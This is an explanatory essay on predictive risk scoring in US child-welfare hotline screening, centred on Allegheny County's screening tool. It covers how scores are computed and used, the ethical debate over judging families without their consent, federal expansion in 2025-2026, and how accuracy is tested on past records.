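# AI judgments about the welfare of people who never consented: the record of child-welfare screening

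## How a report becomes a score, and who is judged

In the United States, child-protection agencies take reports of possible child abuse or neglect, decide which to investigate, and can ask a court to place a child in foster care. Since 2016, a small number of these agencies have used predictive risk models in this work. These are statistical models that estimate from past records how likely a later event is, usually a child's removal from home. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, was the first to use one for this purpose, and its Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has run since August 2016. The AFST gives hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for a reported family. The workers use the tool and the county operates it, so the family members are third parties, meaning people whom an AI system judges but who neither use nor operate it.

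About a third of American children come into contact with the child-protection system before they turn 18, according to research cited in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract to the county, so they have a stake in how it is perceived, but their account of how it works is detailed and mostly matches the county's own documents.

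### From the telephone call to the court

In an invented case, a teacher in Pittsburgh calls the hotline about Owen, who is eight. For a month Owen has come to school hungry and in the same clothes, and he has told a classmate that nobody is home at night. He lives with his mother, Ruth; his five-year-old sister, Katie; Ruth's partner, Mark; and Mark's fourteen-year-old daughter, Leah. The teacher has met only Ruth and Owen.

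The call is a referral, meaning a report to a child-protection agency about possible abuse or neglect. Referrals reach the county through its own hotline or the state hotline, ChildLine, and state staff sort them into two legal classes. If a referral alleges abuse or severe neglect, the county must start investigating within 24 hours. This class made up 17% of reports in 2015, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The other class, which includes Owen's referral, consists mainly of neglect allegations, and the county may choose whether to investigate them.

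According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a call screener goes over the account with the teacher, checks it against official records and adds other relevant people in the household, which is how Mark and Leah enter the file. The screener then runs the AFST and makes a recommendation, which a supervisor reviews. Together they can screen the referral in, which sends it on for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without an investigation. They can also send a worker to see the child first, a step known as a field screen. When the county introduced the AFST, it required field screens if an affected child was three or younger, if the family had reached its fourth referral in two years without an investigation, or if a child attended school at home or online. Staff could order one in any other case where they wanted to know more. In this example, none of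 the three conditions fits Owen's household and nobody orders a visit.

If they screen the referral in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, speaks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may gather medical information. The investigator must finish within 60 days of the report and substantiates the allegation if the evidence supports it. The investigator and a supervisor also decide whether to open a case, which can bring monitoring by a social worker, or services that may be voluntary or mandatory. Removal, which means taking a child from home and into foster care, requires a court order. A judge can issue one at any point during the investigation or after a case has opened, if there is an unresolved imminent danger.

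Most referrals do not lead to foster care. Between April 2010 and May 2016, before the AFST, the county screened in, or chose to investigate, 48% of the referrals on which it had a choice. Among children in referrals from 2010 to 2014, 13% of those it screened in entered foster care within two years, compared with 5% of those it screened out.

The teacher, the state employee who classifies the call, the screener and the supervisor all shape the screening decision, and the model adds its score. Ruth, Mark and the three children have no part in it. Unless a worker makes a field screen, the procedure includes no step for asking them whether the teacher is right. The score never leaves the screening office. Nobody reported anything about Mark or Leah, but the county consults their records because they share an address with Owen. The county makes more than 80 such screening decisions a day.

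### What the model computes

Screeners could already look up most of this before 2016. Allegheny County's Data Warehouse links records on individuals across child protection, courts, jail, mental health, homelessness and other services, and the county expected screeners to review them. But it gave screeners little guidance on how to weigh the records, and it could not tell whether they had opened them. One screener might count a father's old conviction against a family while another ignored it. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to the families they decided not to investigate, so they had little chance to improve. The county commissioned the AFST to help screeners use these records more quickly and consistently.

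The first step is to link the people in the referral to their records. The model uses data about the alleged victim, other children in the home, parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the inputs include past referrals and other dealings with child protection, past and present involvement with the courts, the jail and other county systems, and information from the child's birth record. Race is not an input. For the first version, the developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 items of administrative data available at screening. The teacher's story about hungry mornings reaches the decision through the screener and is not among the model's listed inputs.

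The second step turns records into a probability. A regression gives each item of data a weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the sum into an estimate of risk. With hundreds of items, many of which overlap, an ordinary regression tends to fit accidents of the past data that will not recur. Since late 2018 the county has used weights from LASSO, a regularised regression, which means one that penalises complexity. LASSO chooses the weights β₁ to βₖ that make the following total as small as possible:

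prediction error on past referrals + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|)

The second term penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, and λ sets how large the penalty is. An item that improves the predictions by less than the penalty it adds gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. Each remaining item has the same weight in every referral until the developers refit the model.

The AFST estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal within two years if the county screens the referral in. Removal is a proxy target, a recorded event that the model predicts in place of what matters, here maltreatment. The county's databases contain court orders but no direct measure of what happens to a child in private. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".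 That is looser than what the model estimates, because a child can suffer harm that no court hears of, and a court can remove a child by mistake.

Version 1, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, also predicted re-referral, meaning another report about the same child. The county dropped this second target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. That seems sound, since anyone can cause a re-referral by making a phone call, whereas a removal needs a judge. Removal is still an imperfect measure, because it also depends on how investigators and courts treat a family, and Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that these decisions are open to error and bias. Tests on past records can assess how well the scores predict removal and whether they track anything beyond it.

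The model calculates a separate score for each child in the home, since their histories can differ, and in the last step the screener is shown only the highest. Suppose Owen's score is 12, Katie's is 11 and Leah's is 18, because Leah spent a year in foster care when she was small. The screener sees an 18 for the household, although the teacher called about Owen and has never met Leah.

### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

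When the highest score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a notice that the high-risk protocol applies instead of the numerical score, and the software sets the decision to "screen in" by default. (The Allegheny County Department of Human Services puts the age limit at under 16, a difference that affects few families.) A supervisor must then explicitly approve any decision to screen the referral out. A decision that departs from what the score or its protocol recommends is called an override, and supervisors make overrides regularly.

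The low-risk protocol instead sets the default to "screen out", and it is easier to override because a decision to investigate doesn't need a supervisor's approval. The county added it in November 2018 for referrals whose highest score was below 10 and whose children were all over 11. At first, only about 4% of referrals met these criteria. In October 2019 the county widened the protocol to referrals with scores of 12 or less and no child aged six or younger. For referrals that fall under neither protocol, the screener sees the score itself and there is no default.

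These cutoffs are policy. Small facts about Owen's household can change which side of them it falls on, even if nothing changes in his own situation. If Leah lived elsewhere, the highest score in the home would be 12, and the screener would see "12" with no recommendation, because Katie is five. If Leah lived elsewhere and Katie were seven, the software would recommend closing the referral. In the summer of 2019, it would have made no recommendation for those same ages and scores, because the county had not yet widened the rule.

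The score is not used after the screening decision. Investigators and caseworkers never see it, and they work in regional offices, away from the screeners in the central office. This separation protects the family, since an investigator who knew the score was 18 might be more inclined to find problems. It also protects the evidence of the model's accuracy. If investigators and judges acted on the score, a high score could help bring about the removal it predicts, and the model would look more accurate than it was. The score can still contribute to a removal indirectly, because when the county screens in a referral on the basis of the score, an investigator enters the home and may then find grounds for removal.

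### False positives and false negatives

A screening decision can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the county screens the referral in, and the investigator learns that Ruth worked nights for a month while the washing machine was broken, that Mark was home with the children, and that Owen skipped breakfast because he overslept. The decision was a false positive, because the family didn't need to be investigated. By then a stranger has inspected the bedrooms and questioned people who know the family, and Ruth has spent up to two months wondering whether she would lose her children. If instead the supervisor overrides the protocol and the county screens the referral out, but Owen and Katie really are alone every night, the decision is a false negative, because the children needed an investigation and didn't get one. Children bear the harm of a false negative, while parents bear much of the harm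 of a false positive, though a needless investigation can hurt children too.

No database records which investigations were needed, so researchers use stand-ins. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a false negative when the county screens out a referral and a child from it enters foster care within six months. Their first measure of false positives counts screened-in referrals from which no child enters foster care within six months, and their second counts screened-in referrals in which the county substantiates no allegation.

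The choice between the two measures makes a large difference to the false positive rate. Suppose the investigator does find the children alone at night, substantiates neglect and arranges evening childcare, and no child is placed in foster care. This is a false positive by the foster-care measure but a correct decision by the substantiation measure, and most people would probably agree that it was correct. For the same set of decisions on neglect referrals about White children before the county introduced the AFST, the false positive rate is 37% by the foster-care measure and 22% by the substantiation measure.

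A false negative rate based on later removals counts only the failures that came to light and were severe enough for a court to act. If the county screens Owen out and nobody calls again, the neglect may continue without his ever entering foster care. The decision then appears correct in the data. An error rate in this field therefore means little unless the reader knows which event the researchers counted.

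### Where agencies use such tools in late 2026

Ten years after Allegheny County began using an automated model, few agencies have followed. Most still rely on manual tools, in which a worker answers a fixed list of questions and adds up the points. About two thirds of states use some version of one such tool, Structured Decision Making. Safe and Stable Futures, an organisation that campaigns for automated models, lists them in use in Northampton County in Pennsylvania; Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer Counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County; and the state of Idaho. Douglas County's tool, which uses child-welfare and public-benefit records to help triage calls, began as a year-long randomised trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

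Agencies use these tools for different purposes. Los Angeles uses its model to help supervisors monitor open investigations, so it does not affect which calls lead to an investigation. Idaho has gone furthest in scale. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported in December 2025 that the state planned a pilot for January and a statewide launch for March 2026, with separate modules for intake, supervision and mapping family relationships. The article also lists Oregon as a user, but Oregon had by then stopped using a tool over concerns about its effect on Black families.

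The federal government now wants many more agencies to join them. An executive order of November 2025 told the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services that oversees child-welfare funding, to expand states' use of predictive analytics. ACF held a roundtable for 21 state and local agencies in December 2025 and published an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), on March 5, 2026. Some secondary sources date the brief to 2025, probably because ACF's press release of May 28, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), places both the brief and the roundtable a year too early.

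In the brief, ACF advocates for the tools, arguing that manual assessments are slow, prone to human error and barely predictive, and that automated models are more accurate, more consistent and take less staff time. It suggests uses beyond the hotline, from monitoring children who remain at home to recruiting foster carers and matching them with children. ACF also cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that the models can improve safety and reduce disparities, a claim that needs checking study by study.

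In the summer, ACF's notice to applicants, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offered ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, $6 million in all, for three-year projects. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, which excluded counties such as Allegheny. Applicants had to explain how they would monitor and recalibrate their models, how they would set risk thresholds and what room they would leave for overrides. ACF also expected them to involve families and community groups in design and oversight. The notice bars grantees, as far as the law permits, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. It is unclear from the wording whether this rules out an audit of a model's racial effects, and the restriction seems at odds with the brief's claim that the models reduce disparities.

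OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, a federal page dated August 13, 2026, lists the jurisdictions ACF chose: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. The projects' start date was September 30. In StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, Alex Adams, the assistant secretary who runs ACF, called them "decision support, not decision making."

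Of the ten grantees, some will score hotline calls, as the AFST does, while others will work on foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork. Indiana has begun to build an algorithm that matches foster children with families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Nebraska's plans may reach further than Allegheny's. In *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026), the state's Department of Health and Human Services announced that its own staff will build a statewide platform to identify children and families at higher risk "before a crisis occurs". If that means scoring families before anyone has reported them, the third parties will include anyone with a record in the state's systems, not only people like Ruth, about whom somebody has made a call.

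The grants are small, about $200,000 a year for each jurisdiction. A standing federal subsidy could matter more. Adams told StateScoop that states don't need to wait for another round of grants, because the federal government already pays half of their qualified costs for predictive risk modelling through open-ended funding.

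## Whether people may be judged without their consent

Child-protection agencies have never needed a parent's consent to look into a report. If Ruth could stop an inquiry by refusing it, the county could protect only those children whose parents wanted it to. Owen is too young to consent for himself, and he has at least as much at stake as his mother. American law still requires the state to justify interfering in family life. In *Child Welfare's Legitimacy Crisis* (2026), part of Zach Laris's newsletter, the child-welfare scholar Jill Duerr Berrick cites *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), in which Justice O'Connor placed parental rights among the oldest liberties the US Supreme Court recognises. Berrick argues that an agency's authority depends on both the law and public confidence that its decisions are fair. The dispute over the AFST is about what could make it fair to score a family without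 its consent.

### The case for scoring

Before the launch, Allegheny County asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley, for an ethical review. The county calls the review independent, but its Department of Human Services published a methodology report that lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. That connection is a reason to check their arguments carefully.

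In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), Dare and Gambrill concede at the outset that meaningful consent to this kind of modelling is difficult and perhaps impossible to get, because agencies pool data from many sources and use it for new purposes. Some people also had no real choice about giving up the data. The law requires birth and court records, and a family that needs a public service may have to supply personal details to receive it.

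Dare and Gambrill defend going ahead without consent mostly on the ground that someone has called the county about the family. The call gives the county at least some reason to inquire into that family, which it would lack if it scored every newborn. It also limits the number of families whose records the county opens. They further argue that if screeners could already consult those records, the tool is a more effective way of doing something the county was allowed to do. They add that the strength of this last argument depends on how far the tool provides only what "a diligent call screener" could in principle have found.

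The argument works fairly well for Ruth, because the teacher is worried about how she looks after Owen. It works less well for Leah, whose time in foster care raises the household's score to 18 although nobody has alleged anything about her. Dare and Gambrill think a call about one child can justify looking at the records of others in the home, but they ask for protocols on how staff use them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) goes further and denies that either consent or the use of such records is a relevant concern. It argues that screeners could already open all the data, that the county owns the data and may use it to protect children, and that only staff who would have used the data anyway see the result.

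That answers whether the county may open Leah's file, but not Dare and Gambrill's qualification. A screener could have read the whole file, but could not have worked out how often removal followed tens of thousands of earlier referrals with similar records. The estimate is therefore new information about the household, even though it is based on existing records.

Dare and Gambrill's other argument is about accuracy. The county has to decide every referral, so they compare the model with the methods the county would otherwise use. They hold that predictive models make fewer errors than manual tools or experienced professionals, and that the models' errors are easier to measure. They conclude that there are "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, says in NCJA's *Child Welfare and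 AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that staff shouldn't have to make thousands of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners before 2016 closed 27% of the highest-risk referrals and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If the risk ranking came from the model, as seems likely, these figures show how often screeners disagreed with the model, not how often they were wrong.

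It is right to compare the tool with existing practice, and the comparison answers any objection that would apply equally to a screener with a file. But Dare and Gambrill go too far when they write that it is hard to conceive of an ethical argument against the most accurate instrument. If the county could improve its predictions by putting a microphone in the kitchen of every family with a past referral, most people would refuse to allow it, even if the microphones exposed some real neglect. The county itself leaves race out of the AFST, and presumably would still do so if including it made the predictions a little better.

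Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee both fewer needless investigations and fewer missed cases, although Dare and Gambrill suggest it will. Imagine 1,000 referrals, of which 100 need an investigation. The old method investigates 400 families and finds 70 of the 100, so 330 investigations are needless and 30 cases are missed. A better model that also selects 400 might find 85, which reduces both errors. But if the county trusts the new model enough to investigate 600 families, and finds 95, the needless investigations rise to 505. Someone still has to decide how many families to investigate, and the model's accuracy doesn't determine that number.

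Dare and Gambrill attached conditions to their approval. Only trained staff who need the score should see it, and their training should cover confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's existing beliefs. The response to a high score should be supportive and no more intrusive than necessary. The county must also have effective help to offer, a requirement they take from the World Health Organization's principles for medical screening, which say a treatment must exist for the condition being screened. The county must not use the tool as an excuse to cut staff or budgets. In response, the county gave screeners three hours of training, hired outside evaluators and adopted a policy that the score "should never override" a worker's clinical judgment.

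### Records that people gave up to get help

In Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, observes that the county's Data Warehouse records parents who turn to public programmes for childcare or addiction treatment, but not wealthier parents who hire a nanny or pay a private doctor. She says the model therefore "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting".

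The county accepts part of this. "We definitely oversample the poor," Dalton told Eubanks (2018), adding that the county still thought the data could help to protect children. Eubanks also infers from a county statement that receiving public services raises the score for 55% of families. If so, a record of getting help counts against most parents, but not all.

Some of this concern is about accuracy, which tests on past records can partly address. The objection to reusing records would stand even if every score were right. A mother tells a county counsellor about her drinking to get treatment. Years later, the county uses the record of that treatment to help decide whether to send an investigator to her home. Eubanks argues that agencies should obtain data without making families trade one basic right, such as privacy or family integrity, for another, such as food or shelter. A consent form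 wouldn't help much, because a parent who needs the service will sign it.

Dare and Gambrill would answer that screeners opened these records long before 2016, and that a county that knowingly ignored a parent's relapse would be hard to defend if a child then died. This is persuasive when a record clearly bears on the call, for example when a neighbour reports that a parent has passed out and the file shows recent treatment for alcohol. It is much less persuasive when an old record is linked to the present allegation only by a correlation in other families' data, and neither the client nor the counsellor could have foreseen that use.

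Reuse may also deter people from asking for help. Dorothy Roberts, a professor of law and sociology at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this argument in The Regulatory Review's *The Regulation of Black Families* (2022). Teachers, doctors and social-service staff must report suspected maltreatment, so a struggling parent has reason to avoid the people best placed to help. Eubanks adds that if parents stay away from services because they fear a high score, the resulting stress could lead to the abuse or neglect that the tool is meant to prevent. Both effects are plausible, but neither author measures how many parents stay away because of a score. The Social Science Research Council describes families in New York as unaware that the city's agency scores them, and a score can't deter parents who don't know about it. Fear of being reported, which existed before the models, is probably the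 larger deterrent.

### Imposing a risk on someone who hasn't agreed to it

The county exposes somebody to a risk without their consent whether it investigates Owen's referral or closes it. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid both choices, so it can't help a screener decide between them.

Driving also puts people at risk without their consent, including pedestrians. Societies permit it because nearly everyone gains from the roads, the risk to each person is small, and drivers have a duty to take care. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to prediction. They argue that a fairness rule should specify the risks of misclassification that the affected groups "cannot reasonably reject". The wording follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an arrangement is wrong if someone has a better reason to refuse it than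 others have to insist on it.

The AFST is harder to justify by that test than driving is, because its risks are spread so unevenly. A family with few county records gets the hotline's protection with little risk of a false high score, while a poor family with many records runs a much greater risk. Poor parents could reasonably reject errors that the county can easily avoid, but they couldn't reasonably reject every version of the tool, since their own children stand to gain if it finds real danger that a screener would have missed.

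Much then depends on how bad a needless investigation is. Dare and Gambrill think the AFST escapes the usual objection to predictive policing. They write that when police stop young Black men because of past stops, biased records lead to more stops, whereas a high AFST score leads to a visit that can establish the family's true situation and offer help. But Roberts writes in The Regulatory Review that caseworkers can arrive unannounced at any hour, question everyone in the household and make children undress, and that they routinely search homes without a warrant. By her figures, agencies investigate the families of nearly 3.5 million children a year, and more than half of Black children go through an investigation before they turn 18. Roberts wants to dismantle the system and replace it. Child Welfare Monitor's *Torn apart* (2022), a review of the book behind her essay, calls the book misguided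 on both history and data, though it grants that some of her criticisms are valid.

Even readers who disagree with Roberts about abolition can see a problem in Dare and Gambrill's contrast. By their own account, stop and search produces more arrests partly because a search is an opportunity to find something. A home visit is such an opportunity too, and whatever the investigator records may feed into the next score. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), which campaigns against unnecessary removals, adds that investigators may hesitate to report that nothing is wrong. They don't see the score, but they know that the AFST exists and probably led to the visit. NCCPR offers no test of this. If it is right, the visit corrects fewer of the model's mistakes than Dare and Gambrill hoped.

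### Judging one family by what happened to others

Each point on the AFST's scale covers 5% of the distribution of estimated risk, so a score of 18 puts a household between the 85th and 90th percentiles. The critics' remaining objection is that this number describes families with similar records and is weak evidence of what happens in Ruth's home. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) describes a philosophical version of the objection, which holds that discrimination is wrong because it judges individuals by generalisations about their group. Its example is a border force that singles out travellers from Muslim-majority countries.

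*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) offers a good reply. It points out that predictive algorithms are useful because they combine many features of a person, which is quite unlike treating people according to one group they belong to. With hundreds of possible inputs, Ruth's household may be the only one with its exact records. Human screeners generalise too. One who thinks that hungry children in unwashed clothes are often neglected is relying on what happened to other children. *Fairness in Machine Learning* suggests that how permissible a generalisation is may depend on whom and how many people it misjudges, and on what it would cost to make it more accurate.

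So generalising can't be the whole problem. But the teacher's call still differs from the score. If Owen had come to school fed and in clean clothes, the teacher would have had no reason to call, but the score would still have been 18 because it comes from Leah's past. A score can be a good guide to where to look without being any evidence of what Ruth did last month.

Dare made a similar point in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013), an earlier review of a New Zealand model that scored small children in families on benefits. Dare recommended that staff training stress that families the model picked out had done nothing wrong and that most never would. Of the children in the model's top tenth for risk, 48% had a substantiated finding of maltreatment by the age of five, so slightly more than half did not.

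In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) turn this into a duty of the decision-maker. However accurate a rule is on average, some people will be exceptions to it through no fault of their own. One cause is what they call partial observability, where two families look identical in the data but differ in something the data leaves out. Ruth's household, with Mark at home in the evenings, might have the same records as one where the children really are alone, and the model must then score both alike. Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should try to rule out that the person is an exception, and try harder as the possible harm grows. When the harm could be severe, the decision-maker should start by presuming that the person is an exception, so the person doesn't have to prove that the rule made a mistake. Their legal precedent is *Woodson v. North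 Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the individual offender.

A parent is usually the person best placed to explain an exception. In *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing*, Glaberson (2024) draws on experience representing parents in Brooklyn and on the idea of epistemic injustice, a harm done to people as knowers. Glaberson argues that child-protection agencies have long discounted what parents know about their own families, and that scoring makes this worse by treating parents as mere sources of data. The AFST didn't create the silence in Ruth's case, since screeners could already close or pursue many referrals without speaking to the family before 2016. But a precise-looking number might make a busy screener feel less need to find out more.

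### What a model adds to a human judgment

Lack of consent is not a reason to prefer a human screener to a model, because the screener reads the same files without consent and brings prejudices that nobody can inspect. An argument against using a model has to be based on what the model changes about screening.

When a model replaces human screeners, its errors repeat. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a job applicant whom a popular hiring algorithm underrates. If one employer misjudges the applicant, another may see the same CV differently, but if they all use the algorithm, the applicant may lose every job. Suppose a resentful neighbour reports Ruth three times in a year. Three human screeners might judge the reports differently, and one might recognise the grudge. The model would give a high score each time for as long as Leah's record counted heavily. Because past referrals are among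 its inputs, the first false report could also raise the score for the third.

Indiana's welfare system shows how much damage a mistake repeated across many cases can do, although it used no risk prediction. In late 2006, the governor announced a plan to automate the state's eligibility checks. According to Scientific American, the automated system couldn't distinguish honest mistakes or clerical errors from attempted fraud. Indiana issued a million denials in three years, 54% more than in the three years before.

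Uniformity also has advantages. A model weighs identical records identically, whoever is on shift. If it overestimates the risk for some kind of family, researchers can discover this from past records and the county can correct the weights for everyone at once, which nobody can do with the hunches of a whole hotline staff.

The other change is that a model outlasts the decision that justified it. In *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (2019), Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, reviewed a later county scheme to score newborns and also considered the AFST. He warned of function creep, in which data, software and expertise built for one task spread to others that the public never approved. Deleting old scores offers little protection, because anyone with the same records and model can recalculate them. Veale recommended a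 binding public pledge, enforceable by outsiders, on how the county would use the newborn scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews* (2020) referred to a local task force on public algorithms and made no such commitment. The rule that AFST scores stay in the screening office likewise depends on future officials choosing to keep it.

### What might stand in for consent

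Being able to refuse a judgment gives a person some protection against a bad one. Because Ruth can't refuse, other safeguards have to make bad judgments rarer and easier to undo. Those safeguards can't depend on anything the county has agreed to on her behalf. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that, with AI agents, the party who grants permission is often not the party who needs a remedy.

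The first requirement is accuracy, because the case for the AFST depends on it. The tool should predict better than whatever the county would use without it, at the cutoffs the county actually uses. It should also predict maltreatment, not only removal, the proxy it is built to predict. If it failed either test, Dare and Gambrill's own argument would count against using it.

A tool that is accurate on average can still concentrate its mistakes on one group, so equal treatment needs a separate check. The check is for unwarranted disparities, which are differences in treatment between groups whose children face the same risk of future maltreatment. Closing the gap isn't enough, because a county could do that by needlessly investigating more White families, as NCCPR accuses Allegheny of doing.

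There must also be a person who can correct the model's errors. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) grounds this in Aristotle's remark that general rules can't settle every human case, and argues that a human in the process can weigh circumstances the algorithm leaves out. That person needs information from outside the model and the freedom to act on it. The county has been inconsistent about that freedom. Its policy is that the score never overrides clinical judgment, but its web page states that the county must investigate when a score reaches the highest levels, and the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* notes that only a supervisor can override this. The county also arguably reduced screeners' access to outside information. Dare and Gambrill had highlighted evidence that screeners were more inclined to screen out Black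 children when they had to make a field screen visit first. When the county introduced the AFST, it stopped requiring these visits for children aged four to six and left them to staff discretion.

The family also needs contestability, the practical ability to learn of a judgment, see its grounds, correct errors and get a review. Veale writes that a county could voluntarily offer a plain explanation on request and access to all the data behind the score. He also warns against relying on this alone, because the parents with the most reason to challenge a score are often the least able to take on a bureaucracy. Outside researchers should therefore be able to examine the model as well.

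Finally, the response should be in proportion to the evidence. Dare's New Zealand review recommended that families with high scores be free to decline any help, and Veale asked the county to keep its newborn scores away from investigations. The county agreed, and it lets parents opt out of the newborn scoring without affecting a child-welfare case. A family in Allegheny can therefore refuse a score that might bring an offer of help, but not one that might bring an investigator. Dare and Gambrill could reply that the telephone call makes the difference because it gives the county a reason to look at Owen, but that reason is only as strong as the call itself. If the allegation is weak and the 18 comes from Leah's childhood, that might justify ringing the school again or sending someone to see Owen, but a full investigation should wait for evidence about Owen himself.

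## How well the scores predict: tests on past records

An agency's files record what happened to thousands of families after earlier calls, so researchers can check a model's predictions without waiting years for new outcomes. They build the model without some of the old referrals, then score those referrals as if the calls had just come in and compare the scores with what happened.

### How a test on old cases works

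Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, uses a tool much like the AFST, and the tool's developers published an unusually full account of how they tested it. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) began with 221,519 records from the Denver area and Larimer County, each covering one child in one referral. They fitted the model on about 70% of the records and tested it on the other 30%. If they had tested it on the same records, a model that had fitted chance patterns in them would have looked far more accurate than it was.

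Even a test on unseen records can overstate how well a model predicts. Siblings in one referral share most of their family's history, so a model trained on one child's record already has information about the other's. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, therefore kept all the children from one call on the same side of the split in Allegheny data. Old files also contain details that nobody knew at the time of the call, such as the name of a boyfriend whom an investigator met two weeks later. The data at a real hotline are less complete. Douglas County's system originally linked people to their past records only if their name, social security number and date of birth all matched, so one missing birth date could hide a person's whole history. The county later improved the matching, and the developers check every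 quarter whether the tool still predicts as well on live calls.

Researchers most often publish the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, they try every possible cutoff and plot the share of removed children that the model flags against the share of other children that it flags. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen child who was removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose two children who were removed scored 18 and 9, and three who weren't scored 15, 6 and 3. Pairing each removed child with each of the others gives six pairs. The removed child has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

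The AFST has an AUC of 0.78, according to *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, which used it as a benchmark for another model. This means that, given one child who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the AFST scores the first child higher about 78% of the time. Hall, Sage and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare*, rate an AUC from 0.70 up to 0.80 as fair and one from 0.80 up to 0.90 as good.

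AUC measures only the ranking, so halving every probability the model produced would leave the AUC unchanged, even though the probabilities would then be badly wrong. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 35% of the children it gives a 35% chance of removal will enter foster care. Calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a model that gave every child the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a screener. In the Denver test data, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with the same score had very similar removal rates whatever their age, gender or race.

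They also compared three kinds of model. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a higher AUC than LASSO and found more of the removals, but they chose LASSO because it was easier to run and interpret. Dare and Gambrill, whose review Douglas County relied on, argued for the most accurate measure. The choice departs from that argument, but giving up some accuracy for a model that people can understand seems reasonable.

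### What a score of 20 means in Douglas County

When the county introduced the tool, a child who scored 20 had a 35% chance of entering foster care within two years, and a child who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who had no part in building the tool, reported these figures in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026).

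Of 100 children who score 20, about 35 will enter foster care. That is what a well-calibrated model should produce, because its estimate for each child was 35%. A supervisor who read the score as a forecast that a child will be removed would be wrong about most of these children.

The county may also have had good reason to investigate the other 65 families. In some, it may have arranged help at home, like the evening childcare in Owen's example, or a grandmother may have taken the child in without a court order. In others, abuse may have gone unnoticed, and in others nothing was wrong. Foster-care records don't distinguish between these groups. If investigators substantiated an allegation for 25 of the 65 families, for example, the 100 would include 65 false positives by the foster-care measure and 40 by the substantiation measure.

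A child who scores 20 is at least seven times as likely to enter foster care as a child who scores below 9, so the model does distinguish higher-risk children from lower-risk ones. But more children score below 9 than score 20. If 2,000 children were spread evenly over the 20 scores, 35 of the 100 with the top score would enter foster care. Among the 800 with scores of 8 or less, the number could be almost 40 if their rate were close to 5%, though it is probably much smaller because the risk falls steeply towards the bottom of the scale. Even so, a county that investigated only the highest scorers would miss many children who later enter foster care.

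Vaithianathan and colleagues also scored Douglas County referrals from January 2016 to April 2017 to see what staff had done without the tool. Staff had investigated 46% of the children with a score of 1, and only 0.3% of those they investigated entered foster care within two years. They had closed the referrals of more than 40% of the children with a score of 20, and 27% of those children were referred again and entered foster care within two years. These results are better evidence than the Allegheny counts of how often screeners disagreed with the model, because they include what later happened to the children. They suggest that staff were overlooking real warning signs in the records.

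Vaithianathan and colleagues list Douglas County among the counties that supplied their data, but Eiermann and colleagues write that the training data excluded it. If the developers did include it, the model had already learned from some of these referrals, and the comparison overstates how well it predicts.

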